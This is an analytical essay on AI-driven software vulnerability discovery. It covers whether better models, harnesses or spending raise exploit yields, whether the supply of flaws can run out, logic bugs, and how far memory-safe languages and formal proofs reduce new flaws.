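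OpenAI compared the two security models on ExploitGym, a test in which a model receives a vulnerability and has to exploit it. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, so the newer model was about 1.5 times as successful. A gain of that size could account for most of the 5.7-fold difference if it applied at every stage of the search. A flaw counted among the 948 only after a scout chose the code, an analyst noticed the flaw, a triage agent reproduced it and another agent exploited it. A model that did 1.5 times as well at each of these four stages would produce 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about five times as many exploits. Nobody has published success rates for the separate stages, so this is only one possible explanation.

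### Model, harness and spending

An AI system can find more vulnerabilities because of a better model, a better harness or more spending, and most totals combine the effects of all three. The comparisons below come closest to separating them.

| Comparison | Result | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State adds workflows to GPT models | About 300 flaws, then about 600 | Harness, possibly also the number of models and the spending | WeLiveSecurity |
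| Arizona State uses properties of known flaws | About 600 flaws, then about 1,000 | Model or harness, depending on what "trained" means | WeLiveSecurity |
| OpenAI runs two models in one harness | 166 kernel exploits, then 948 | Model, including its specialisation for security | Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic repeats its Firefox experiment | 2 exploits, then 181 | Model, at the exploitation stage only | Anthropic |
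| Carlini repeats his kernel search with older models | A small fraction of what Claude Opus 4.6 found | Model, with a very simple harness | The Slop |

The older models in Carlini's comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were only about eight and six months old. Three of the five comparisons therefore show large gains from switching to a model that was only months newer, and this held for models from two companies. There is less evidence for gains from the harness, and it comes mainly from the Arizona State team's first step, which doubled the yield.

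The 5.7-fold gain from models and the twofold gain from harnesses are not directly comparable, because the Arizona State team counted vulnerabilities and OpenAI counted working exploits, which are harder to produce. The size of each gain also depends on the starting point. For example, adding workflows to a system that already has good ones would achieve little. A fair comparison would run an old and a new model in both a simple and an elaborate harness, with the same budget for all four combinations.

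Such an experiment might well find that the two depend on each other. A stronger model needs less help with some tasks. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan recounts how he found a previously unknown kernel flaw in 2025 by sending code to OpenAI's o3 model, without tools or a harness. But he chose the code himself, from a component he had been auditing, and so did by hand some of the work that scouts do in OpenAI's system. A strong model run on the whole kernel without automatic tests would produce thousands of unchecked claims.

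None of these comparisons isolates the effect of spending, which probably matters a lot. A model's output varies between runs, so a second run over the same code may find a flaw that the first missed. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each run, it has a 65% chance of finding it at least once in ten independent runs. A weaker model with a 2% chance per run needs about 52 runs to match that, so it would look just as good if it had five times the budget. Anthropic ran its system a thousand times over the operating system OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

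Running a model more times won't reveal a kind of flaw that it never recognises. As the easily noticed flaws run out, each further run also finds fewer new ones while still producing false alarms that the harness has to test. A graph of flaws found against money spent, for one model in one harness, would show how quickly this happens, but OpenAI's $1.2 million provides only one point.

Forecasts depend on whether more runs, better harnesses or better models are raising yields. Money can buy more runs today, and a good harness can spread quickly once someone publishes it, which would let small teams catch up with large ones. Gains from better models depend on when AI companies release them, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to customers it had approved. If all three keep raising yields, new searches of the same code may keep finding flaws that earlier searches missed.

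### The flaws and software that AI searches reach

The flaws are real. Reproducing one on a running kernel is strong evidence, and there is also outside confirmation. Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed 81 previously unknown flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber as high severity and released fixes.

AI searches also cover far more than a few famous programs. According to Virtualization Review, one autonomous system spent two months searching 3,915 open-source projects. It confirmed 14,090 flaws, and nobody had reported 99.4% of them before. In OpenAI's run, people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. The difference suggests that most of the 3,915 projects had received far less attention than the kernel. The results also do not depend on American models alone. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in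 major open-source projects, including the kernel, TechSpot (2026) reports.

All of those projects are open source, so outside researchers can easily search them. But only the supplier of the hospital's appointment system can read its source code, so independent researchers may find the flaw in the calendar library and never see the code around it. The supplier could run the same kind of search if it has the money and someone on staff who can deal with the results.

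OpenAI's 948 exploits would help an attacker who already had some access to a machine, and Carlini's remotely exploitable flaws could help an attacker gain that access. But attackers don't always need a flaw in the code. Other research released around the conference found that identity or privilege played a part in 75% of completed investigations, according to Virtualization Review. Such cases can involve a stolen password or an employee's account with far more access than the job requires. If a criminal logs in to the hospital's system with a receptionist's password, the software may be working as intended, in which case searching its code would not have revealed the problem.

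## Whether the supply of vulnerabilities can run out

The argument that AI-driven discovery will make software safer holds only if the flaws that people and tools can find are few enough that fixing them leaves noticeably fewer for the next searcher. It isn't enough that the number of flaws is finite, since that is true of any finite program.

Which flaws can be found depends on the searcher's ability. Suppose the calendar library contains twelve flaws. Current models can recognise eight of them, including the unchecked title length. Another three involve meetings that cross a change of time zone, and a searcher would notice them only after working out how the library should treat such meetings. The last is of a kind nobody has thought of yet. If the maintainer runs today's best model until it finds nothing new, he repairs eight flaws and discoveries fall to zero, with four flaws still in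 the code. A better model released the following spring finds the three time-zone flaws, and discoveries rise again. During the first decline, nobody could have told from the rate of discovery whether the library was nearly free of flaws or the model had reached its limit.

### Sparse and dense vulnerabilities

People debated whether vulnerabilities could run out long before language models could read code. In May 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier considered in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* whether the US government should hoard the vulnerabilities it discovers or have them repaired. He argued that the answer depends on how many there are. If they are sparse, defenders can find and repair most of them, and each repair also protects against any criminal or foreign government that already knew about the flaw. Schneier thought they were plentiful, in which case two countries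 searching the same software will mostly find different flaws, and a repair by one hardly affects the other.

Dan Geer, an engineer with a doctorate in biostatistics, took up the question three months later in his Black Hat keynote, "Cybersecurity as Realpolitik", scheduled for 6 August (Black Hat, 2014). He called vulnerabilities sparse if fixing one meaningfully reduces the ways into a system, and dense if fixing one more is a waste of effort. Fixing one of six flaws closes about a sixth of the openings, but "Six-thousand-take-away-one has no detectable value", he said. The mailing-list post *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014) reproduces the passage.

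Geer wanted the US government to offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market, then publish everything it bought. He expected this to work if vulnerabilities were "sparse or even merely numerous". If they were dense, software companies and taxpayers would keep paying without depleting the supply. He believed they were scarce enough, although he warned that machine-written code might change his analysis in a direction he couldn't predict.

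In 2014, skilled people found most serious flaws one at a time, so finding six thousand seemed hopeless. OpenAI has since reproduced kernel flaws for about $700 each. At that price, finding six thousand would cost about $4.2 million. A sizable software company could afford that, provided the last thousand flaws cost no more to find than the first thousand.

### What earlier searches did to the supply

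Ten years before Geer's keynote, Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questioned whether searching depletes the supply of vulnerabilities at all. If it did, discoveries in a given program should become rarer over time. Using public vulnerability records, Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant over long periods. He found no good evidence that quality improved substantially, and without such an improvement, much of the case for finding and patching security holes no longer holds.

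Oliver Friedrichs of the security company Symantec objected that the records mixed easy flaws with difficult ones. In *Paper announcement*, Friedrichs (2004) argued that Rescorla had considered the flaws' severity but not their type, and that the calibre of the bugs people found had risen considerably. This is a good objection because improvements in searching can hide a shrinking supply, as in the earlier example where disclosures rose for three years while the stock shrank.

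Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got around part of the problem by separating old code from new. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), they studied seven and a half years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already present at the start. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. The decline was slow, however, and the median old flaw survived for at least another 2.6 years.

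That is probably the best evidence for depletion from before AI, since the study tracked a group of flaws that new code could not add to. Yet Anthropic's search produced several dozen findings in the same system, OpenBSD, in 2026. Some of those may be in code that developers added after the study. Still, the falling rate of reports in 2005 could only reflect flaws that people were able to find at the time.

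Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk explained why a search seems to run out of flaws even when some remain. For *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), they ran fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same flaws in half the time. Finding additional flaws within a fixed time took many more machines, and each further flaw might require twice as many as the one before.

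Suppose a fuzzer has a one-in-two chance of hitting the easiest flaw in each run, one in four for the next, one in eight for the third, and so on. The tenth flaw then takes about a thousand runs and the twentieth about a million, so at a dollar a run they cost around $1,000 and $1 million. The supply never quite ends, but at some point the next flaw costs more to find than it is worth to either a criminal or a defender. This is a more realistic sense of running out than having no flaws left. The rising cost also makes OpenAI's average of $700 a poor guide to what the next kernel flaw would cost.

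The doubling holds only while the tool stays the same, however. A different tool has different odds of finding each remaining flaw, and some flaws that were hard to find become easy. For example, the flaw behind the four-byte values is easy to find for a model that reads the code.

### An estimate from Echo's test

In November 2026 Echo, a software supply chain company, published a test that can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities one round of AI searching misses. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three widely used open-source projects with the same harness (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one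 model, 20 by two and 1 by all three.

Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. A smaller overlap suggests that more remain unseen. If they catch a hundred fish, mark and release them, then catch another hundred and find that fifty are marked, the first catch was probably about half the lake's fish, so the lake holds around two hundred. If only five are marked, the lake holds around two thousand.

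For more than two searches, ecologists often use an estimator called Chao2, after the statistician Anne Chao:

unseen ≥ (*m* − 1)/*m* × *Q*₁² / (2 × *Q*₂)

Here *m* is the number of searches, *Q*₁ is the number of items found in exactly one search, and *Q*₂ is the number found in exactly two. Echo's figures give (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 unseen flaws. Adding the 121 that the models found brings the total to about 288.

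The formula is easiest to understand if each model has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The number of flaws that exactly one model finds, divided by the number that exactly two find, is then (1 − *p*)/*p*. In Echo's test this ratio is 100/20, or 5, so *p* is one in six. The chance that all three models miss a flaw is (5/6)³, or 58%, and 58% of 288 is 167. Under the same assumption, the expected number of flaws found by all three models is 1.3, and the actual number was 1.

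Real flaws differ in how hard they are to find, and the ones that all three models missed are likely to be harder than average. The true total therefore probably exceeds 288, which is why statisticians call the result a lower bound. The test gives no upper bound, because Echo's projects could contain another thousand flaws that each model had a one-in-100,000 chance of finding, and the result would almost certainly have been the same.

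If the estimate of 288 flaws were right, they would be numerous in Geer's sense but hardly dense. Ten more searches as good as these three would bring the share found above 90%. The original three cost about $355 in total.

But the estimate is fragile because the 121 issues are only potential ones. Different models tend to make different mistakes, so a mistake usually counts as a find by a single model, which inflates the estimate. Reported error rates vary widely. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that people reviewed 1,900 of Claude Mythos's findings and confirmed 1,726 (91%). The reviewers probably saw the best candidates, and Anthropic has not published the accuracy of another 21,000 findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company,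 saw about 30% false positives when it ran several models on its own products. The estimate would drop to 250 if 9% of Echo's single-model issues were wrong, and to 173 if 30% were.

Chao2 also assumes that the models search independently. Models that had learned from the same published bugs would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate of 288 too low. Models with different strengths would make it too high, even though it is meant to be a lower bound. In the extreme case, one model finds every memory error, another every faulty permission check and the third everything else. Together they have found every flaw, but no two models have found the same one, so the formula divides by zero and the estimate is infinite.

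Some evidence suggests that models have different strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a known OpenBSD flaw in three out of three test runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Results also vary between runs of the same model. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the faulty function in all eight attempts but named it as the main problem only once. Part of the disagreement between Echo's models may therefore be chance, and running each model several times would help to separate chance from real differences between the models.

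Finally, Echo's own business addresses the problem it studied. The company has not named the three projects because it is still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers, so nobody else can repeat the search yet.

The evidence for the small overlap is stronger than the evidence for the total of 288. On average, a second model found only about 16% of what a first model had found. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes a separate test that sorted the findings of four models into 53 categories. Only two of those categories appeared in every model's findings, although SRLabs had not validated the findings and one of the models searched only one of the two programs.

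Schneier would have expected this low overlap between searchers' findings if vulnerabilities were plentiful. Searchers do find the same flaws more often in heavily searched software. A third of the kernel flaws that OpenAI exploited were already under public discussion. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that Google and the Anthropic model both found the same flaw in EDK II, code that starts up many servers. Rescorla (2004) wrote on a mailing list that how often people independently rediscover a flaw was "an open question". It still is, and the answer seems to depend heavily on the software.

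### Repeated searches of the same code

If the supply of vulnerabilities is running out, a second search of the same program should find fewer than the first. Mozilla has come closest to running this test in public. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included 271 fixes from a second search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many as the first search produced.

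Even so, Mozilla took the result as good news. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it wrote that "the defects are finite" and that the Firefox team expects to be able to find them all. The team had seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos cannot, nor had it seen Mythos find a flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The team doubts that later models will discover entirely new kinds of flaw in Firefox, because developers build the browser in modules so that people can reason about it. It adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complicated for people to understand.

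The argument is reasonable about kinds of flaw, but it doesn't establish how many flaws of each kind remain. By November, GPT-6 Cyber had found its 81 high-severity flaws in the browser. Some of them may be in code that developers wrote after April, because a browser changes quickly. The drop from 271 to 81 is not a sign of depletion, because the 271 includes flaws of every severity and the two companies may have searched with very different amounts of effort. But 81 serious flaws are too many for the April search to have found nearly all of the browser's flaws.

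The maintainer of radare2, a free toolkit for analysing compiled programs, describes a similar experience in *Myths in R2Land*, published under his online name (pancake, 2026). Early in 2026 he used OpenAI's Daybreak tools to look for bugs and fixed everything they found. In October he signed up for a scanning service that Anthropic had just opened to open-source projects, and two weeks later he received 372 reports. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and he spotted no false positives.

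He then had AI agents investigate each report, repair the flaw and look for the same mistake elsewhere, and one report could lead to four more bugs. The 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require broader redesigns. Years of fuzzing and one AI clean-up had evidently not come close to finding all the bugs. The radare2 case doesn't show how much of the result was due to a better model and how much to a better harness, though pancake gives Anthropic's private harness much of the credit.

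Radare2 has more than a million lines of code, so the 372 reports amount to at most one for every 2,700 lines. That makes a rough estimate for Chrome look less far-fetched. In *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, one speaker supposed that Chrome's 20 million lines of C++ contain one serious bug per thousand lines, or 20,000 bugs. An AI that found ten a day would need five and a half years to find them all. Google has searched Chrome much more thoroughly than anyone had searched radare2, so Chrome's real density is probably lower.

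Other programs appear to have few vulnerabilities left to find. When Claude Mythos searched cURL, it found one low-severity bug, several false positives and an issue that the project considered insignificant, Axios reports. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever said that AI searches had found no serious memory flaws in BoringSSL, Google's encryption library, but many in other libraries that do the same job. The episode's guest, Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, thinks AI mostly finds more flaws in software that was already in bad shape. In his view, it does not provide an endless supply of zero-days in a program as carefully written as OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines.

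Whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense therefore varies by program, and the answer for cURL may not hold for radare2. The program's size and the care its developers have taken also matter. The podcast's speakers disagreed about how much cURL's result proves. One thought the program too simple to be a good test, while another considered it fairly representative of decent, ordinary software.

The broadest search falls between these cases. NOVA, an autonomous system from Palo Alto Networks, confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, an average of 3.6 per project. Virtualization Review reports that the company rated 39.7% of the flaws high or critical. Four flaws in a project would be sparse if there were no others, but NOVA made only a single two-month pass, and Echo's result suggests that another model would have found mostly different flaws.

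The supply of vulnerabilities could be small or large even though 99.4% of NOVA's finds were previously unreported. Maintainers usually repair the flaws that people report, and a search of the current code cannot find a flaw that has been repaired. In the fish example, catching almost no marked fish would imply a very large population only if the marked fish had been put back in the lake.

### Logic bugs

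According to Palo Alto Networks, 92% of the flaws NOVA found were semantic or logic problems, which ordinary fuzzers have difficulty detecting. If that is right, decades of automated searching had barely reduced the supply of such flaws.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a violation of one of the implicit rules, which programmers call invariants, that govern how software should work. In the hospital's appointment system, one rule might be that only the patient or the staff may cancel a booking. If a stranger can cancel it too, nothing crashes, so a fuzzer will miss the bug. To find it, somebody has to know the rule first. Not every logic bug is a vulnerability, since a wrong date on a printed letter may harm nobody, but a broken rule about who may do what often is.

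Anthropic tested four ways of finding these bugs on 21 known examples from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. In one set of trials the model had only the code, and in another it also had the rule that the code broke. Pogorelec (2026) gives the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

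| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to argue, step by step, that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model guides a tool that works out which inputs lead to which parts of the program | 0 | 13 while reading, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| The model helps to run a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

The model could find nearly everything once it knew the rule, but it had difficulty working out what each program was supposed to do. This resembles the case of the time-zone flaws in the calendar library, and it suggests that a company could expose more of its own logic bugs just by writing down its rules.

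The researchers also gave nine models only the code to review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The code and the method stayed the same, so this is unusually direct evidence that better models increase the number of bugs that can be found. All the bugs were already public, however, so the newer models might have found more because their training data included more of them. To check for this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code.

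A benchmark of known bugs leaves out those nobody has found, but Anthropic also searched current software and found new logic bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (a security component for chips), and the Linux eBPF verifier. The verifier checks small programs before the kernel runs them, so an error there can let a dangerous program through. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports more than a hundred violations in the verifier.

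### Whether each better model starts the search again

These results support the claim that searchers never run down a fixed supply, because each better model brings more of the existing flaws within reach. This is a serious reply to the hopeful argument. The number of flaws found in Firefox rose from 22 with one model to 271 with a later one. OpenAI's newer model exploited 5.7 times as many kernel flaws as its older one in the same harness. If such a model arrives every few months, a maintainer may still be working through the flaws the last model found when the next batch comes in.

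Some of the increase could come from greater effort, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that earlier models might have found many of the flaws credited to Mythos if anyone had used them as intensively. The Decoder describes smaller models that recognised some of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although one of them, Qwen3 32B, wrongly classified the faulty OpenBSD code as safe. If an old model can recognise a flaw, the new one has made it easier to find, and defenders could have started work on it sooner. The logic-bug results are harder to explain this way, because every model attempted the same 21 bugs.

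Fuzzing is the closest precedent. Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop in 2013, and in 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs from the service and found that it often caught bugs quickly, but that long quiet periods could end in sudden spikes of new bugs. On a mature program, a fuzzer that once produced crashes within hours may run for weeks without a new one, as expected from Böhme and Falk's doubling.

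Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found high-severity vulnerabilities in projects on which fuzzers had already spent millions of hours of computing time, and that some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. Fuzzing did deplete the flaws that fuzzers find well, but the lack of new findings was not evidence that the software was free of flaws.

This pattern may not continue forever. A model that reads code can in principle recognise any flaw a person could explain to it. That makes it a much more general tool than a fuzzer, so its successor may have less left to find. There is some sign of this in the logic-bug benchmark, where Opus 4.5 missed 16 of the 21 bugs, Mythos 5 missed 10 and Mythos 5.2 missed 6. With only six bugs left, gains of that size can't continue for much longer on that test. Nobody knows how many flaws in real software the latest model would still miss.

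People could also discover entirely new kinds of flaw. One speaker on Security Cryptography Whatever gave the example of SQL injection, a way of slipping database commands into a web form. He recalled that within a couple of months of its discovery, a great deal of software that had seemed sound was easy to break into. He suspected that AI would make more such discoveries likely by letting many more people follow up odd hunches. Zalewski replied that the flaws he had seen AI find so far were of familiar kinds. He also noted that developers can eliminate a whole kind of flaw at its source, as Google has largely done with one that lets attackers run their own scripts in other people's web pages.

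On this evidence, the idea that vulnerabilities can run out is most believable for small, carefully written programs that change slowly, such as BoringSSL. Searches of Firefox, radare2 and the Linux kernel were still finding many old flaws at the end of 2026. In programs of that size, discoveries are more likely to peak after each substantial improvement in the tools, with later peaks shrinking only once the improvements reveal fewer flaws than maintainers have removed.

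Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by proving that a flaw is absent instead of estimating how many remain. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, formally proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs in the process. A formal proof is a computer-checkable mathematical argument that a property holds for every possible input. For the calendar library, the property might be that no invitation can make it write outside its allocated memory. If the proof and its assumptions are sound, no later model, however capable, will find a flaw of that kind in that version. The proof would not cover the time-zone flaws, and the maintainer would have to prove the property again after changing the code.

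## Whether new software will contain fewer flaws

In the long run, new code matters more than old code, because the number of flaws that programmers add each year determines the level at which yearly disclosures settle. The article on ESET's WeLiveSecurity blog argues that this number will logically fall, because developers can use the same AI as everyone else and so will fix flaws before they release their code.

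A stronger claim is that developers can design out whole classes of flaw. If they write the calendar library in a language that checks every length automatically, they can't leave the title length unchecked, regardless of how good the AI is. If they instead rely on an AI system to review the library before release, it may find the flaw, or it may miss it and next year's model could find it.

### Weston's keynote

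David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, made the stronger claim in his keynote on 5 August, "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap". He started from the assumption that serious flaws are scarce. Companies rely on boundaries such as encryption, login systems and the software that separates cloud customers' programs from each other. According to IANS, he said these all depend on few people being able to break them. That assumption used to be reasonable. Tens of thousands of vulnerabilities have been documented, but Weston counted only about 90 exploits a year in real attacks, according to CIO Dive. Most intruders got around the boundaries with stolen passwords or deceptive emails, and those who did use a vulnerability mostly used a known one.

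Weston argued that AI is ending the scarcity. Microsoft was processing nine times as many vulnerabilities a month as in March, and the number was doubling every six weeks. The two figures are consistent, since a ninefold increase at that rate takes about 19 weeks. But Weston added, "We don't know if this curve is going to hold true."

The doubling every six weeks probably didn't continue. By KBY Technologies' count, which covers whole months and not only Patch Tuesday, Microsoft published 662 flaws in its own products in July. At that rate of doubling, the November figure would have been around 4,700, but it was 1,115. A growing queue of unpublished flaws could explain part of the gap. Weston's argument doesn't depend on the doubling, though, because flaws are still not scarce at 1,115 a month, compared with 71 in November 2025.

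He also presented evidence that the flaws can be exploited. MDASH, Microsoft's internal harness for scanning code, found more than 200 kernel vulnerabilities in the company's own version of Linux, and an added module automatically produced 182 demonstrations, many of them fully working exploits. On ExploitGym, he said, AI had produced about 157 working exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities, or 17%. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on that test, which strengthens this part of his case.

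He then argued that faster patching can't be the answer. SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026) summarises his reasoning: attackers have to succeed only once and face no compliance rules, so defenders who try to match their every move will lose. In his view, engineers should therefore spend the time that AI saves them on building software with fewer flaws, using memory-safe languages and formal verification.

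The last step of the argument is the weakest. If flaws are plentiful and patching is too slow, defenders would be better off with fewer flaws, but it doesn't follow that new ways of writing software will reduce their number in time. Attackers can keep searching the old code for as long as hospitals run it. And if most intruders get in with a stolen password, much of the harm has nothing to do with how the software was written.

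### What memory-safe languages rule out

Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, where programmers must keep track of memory themselves. This is why the calendar library could overwrite adjacent memory when an invitation contained a false title length. In Rust, the program would stop before writing past the boundary. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it.

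It is better for a program to stop than to be taken over, but stopping is still a failure. Wallach (2026), of the US defence research agency DARPA, cites an outage at the internet company Cloudflare that involved a crash in Rust code. Rust also does not enforce the hospital's rule about who may cancel a booking.

Weston estimated that about 70% of vulnerabilities involve memory errors. Microsoft Research gives the same estimate for the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixes and assigns CVE numbers to each year. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) noted that the proportion had hardly changed in over a decade, despite tools and training meant to reduce it.

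Memory errors fell from roughly 75% of Google's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, Weston said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026). These figures seem to describe Android, since *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) gives 76% for Android in 2019 and 35% in 2022. Google achieved this by writing much of its new code in safer languages rather than rewriting all of the old code, while people kept finding and fixing flaws in the rest.

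A falling share of memory flaws doesn't necessarily mean there are fewer of them, though. Suppose Android had 75 memory flaws and 25 others in 2019. The memory share would fall to 20% if memory flaws dropped to about 6 and the others stayed at 25, but also if memory flaws stayed at 75 and the others grew to 300. Weston's other figure is stronger evidence. Google reported no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in 5 million lines of new code in safer languages. A speaker on Security Cryptography Whatever supposed a density of one serious bug per 1,000 lines for Chrome's C++, which would mean 5,000 in 5 million lines. The true density in Android may be far lower, but zero would still be remarkable.

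A commentary in Lawfare points out that Geer's worry about dense vulnerabilities may not matter if AI tools begin to neutralise entire classes of them. If 70% of his 6,000 flaws are memory errors, eliminating memory errors would remove 4,200 flaws.

The benefit of memory-safe languages depends on which kinds of flaws searchers find next. Palo Alto Networks classed 92% of the flaws NOVA found as semantic or logic problems, which memory-safe languages mostly don't prevent. The 92% and 70% figures describe different software, since the 70% comes from companies with a lot of C and C++ code, while many of NOVA's 3,915 projects were probably already in memory-safe languages. Still, AI is good at finding the flaws that Rust permits, so the 70% figure may overstate how much Rust would reduce future disclosures.

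Even the guarantee about memory has gaps. Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves, which they must do to call a library written in C. Princeton's *New tool protects updated code from legacy vulnerabilities* explains that nearly every program relies on such older code somewhere. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used AI tools to find memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, which nearly all Rust programs use. Ordinary safe code could trigger some of these errors. But unsafe code is usually a small part of a Rust program, so reviewers have much less to check than in a C program, where any line might contain a memory error.

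### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof can cover the booking rule. The hospital's supplier first has to write it down exactly:

for every person *p* and booking *b*: if cancel(*p*, *b*) succeeds, then *p* is the patient named in *b* or *p* is on the staff list

A tester might try a few dozen combinations of *p* and *b*, but a proof covers every possible combination, including those nobody would think to try.

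A program that has been proved correct can still have flaws if the statement that was proved is wrong or relies on a false assumption. If the supplier of a booking program forgot to specify that parents may cancel for their children, the proof can still succeed, but parents who try to cancel will get an error message. The proof also assumes that the staff list is accurate, so a receptionist who has left but is still on the list can cancel bookings.

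Weston said that Microsoft had used agents to do much more of this work than before. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents caught one flaw that "would have been pretty catastrophic" and that had passed every test and expert review. Programmers have traditionally had to annotate code with what each part assumes and guarantees, and Microsoft Research describes that labour as a bottleneck. Microsoft is also rewriting SymCrypt, its encryption library, in Rust and applying formal verification tools to it. Verification can also be used without changing languages. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification applied it to parts of the kernel written in C and found a defect.

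Proof coverage is still limited. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, lists AI-produced proofs for more than a hundred libraries, probably the ones that Claude produced with Theorem. The proofs show that the code won't crash when called through the entry points a fuzzer would use, on inputs up to a limited size. This is useful, but it falls far short of proving that the libraries are secure.

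### Old bugs in new Rust

The day after Weston spoke, Yan Shoshitaishvili told the same conference that his attempts to rewrite critical C and C++ libraries in Rust had not got rid of the bugs. Forrester said this complicated Weston's message, and it must have sounded like a rebuttal to the audience.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes what is very probably the same work in more detail. In a project called SafeLibs, AI agents rewrote 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, including libpng, which handles PNG images, and libgcrypt, which provides encryption. Other programs can switch to the new versions without changes. The team gave the agents information about flaws that people had found in the originals, except memory errors, and told them not to repeat those flaws. It then ran a single AI search over the new versions, supplying it with information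 about the old flaws too. On average, the search identified several re-created vulnerabilities in each library.

The paper doesn't sort these flaws by kind, but most are presumably logic errors, since the rewritten code is memory-safe and the warnings concerned non-memory flaws. Rewriting can easily bring such errors back. Suppose that in 2018 someone noticed that a repeating meeting that ends before it starts sends the calendar library into an endless loop, and the maintainer added a line to prevent it. Ordinary invitations never need that line, so a programmer or an AI that rebuilds the library from its normal behavior will leave it out.

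This result limits Weston's claim but doesn't refute it. Bajaj and colleagues call the new libraries "memory-safer than their originals", and Weston conceded that memory-safe languages can't eliminate every kind of flaw, which is why he also recommended formal verification. The result does weaken the case for rewriting as an easy way to clean up old code, because the C versions had already received fixes for these flaws. A rewrite removes memory errors, including ones nobody has found yet, but may bring back logic errors that developers fixed years ago. The paper doesn't count the flaws still in the originals, so it can't settle which version is safer overall.

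New software written by human programmers has also contained flaws. Coreutils is the set of basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files on Linux, and a project called uutils has rewritten it in Rust. Canonical, which develops the Linux system Ubuntu, made the new version the default in Ubuntu 25.10, then had the security firm Zellic audit it before the 26.04 release. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* (2026) reports 113 issues in two rounds, most of which the developers have since fixed. Zellic rated seven of the 73 issues in the first round critical and eleven high (Coopersmith, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, 2026).

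Forty-four of the 113 received CVEs. One important group is race conditions, in which somebody changes a file after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. CIRCL lists one in the command that creates folders, which could briefly expose a folder's permissions. Funk (2026) notes in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that Canonical kept the old C versions of the copy, move and delete commands in Ubuntu 26.04 because of such races.

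Arthur observes in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that Rust's compiler caught none of the 44 CVEs. This is expected, since the auditors examined code that had already passed the compiler, which would have caught any flaw it could detect. The audit is good evidence about which flaws remain in Rust code, but it doesn't show how many memory errors the same programmers would have made in C.

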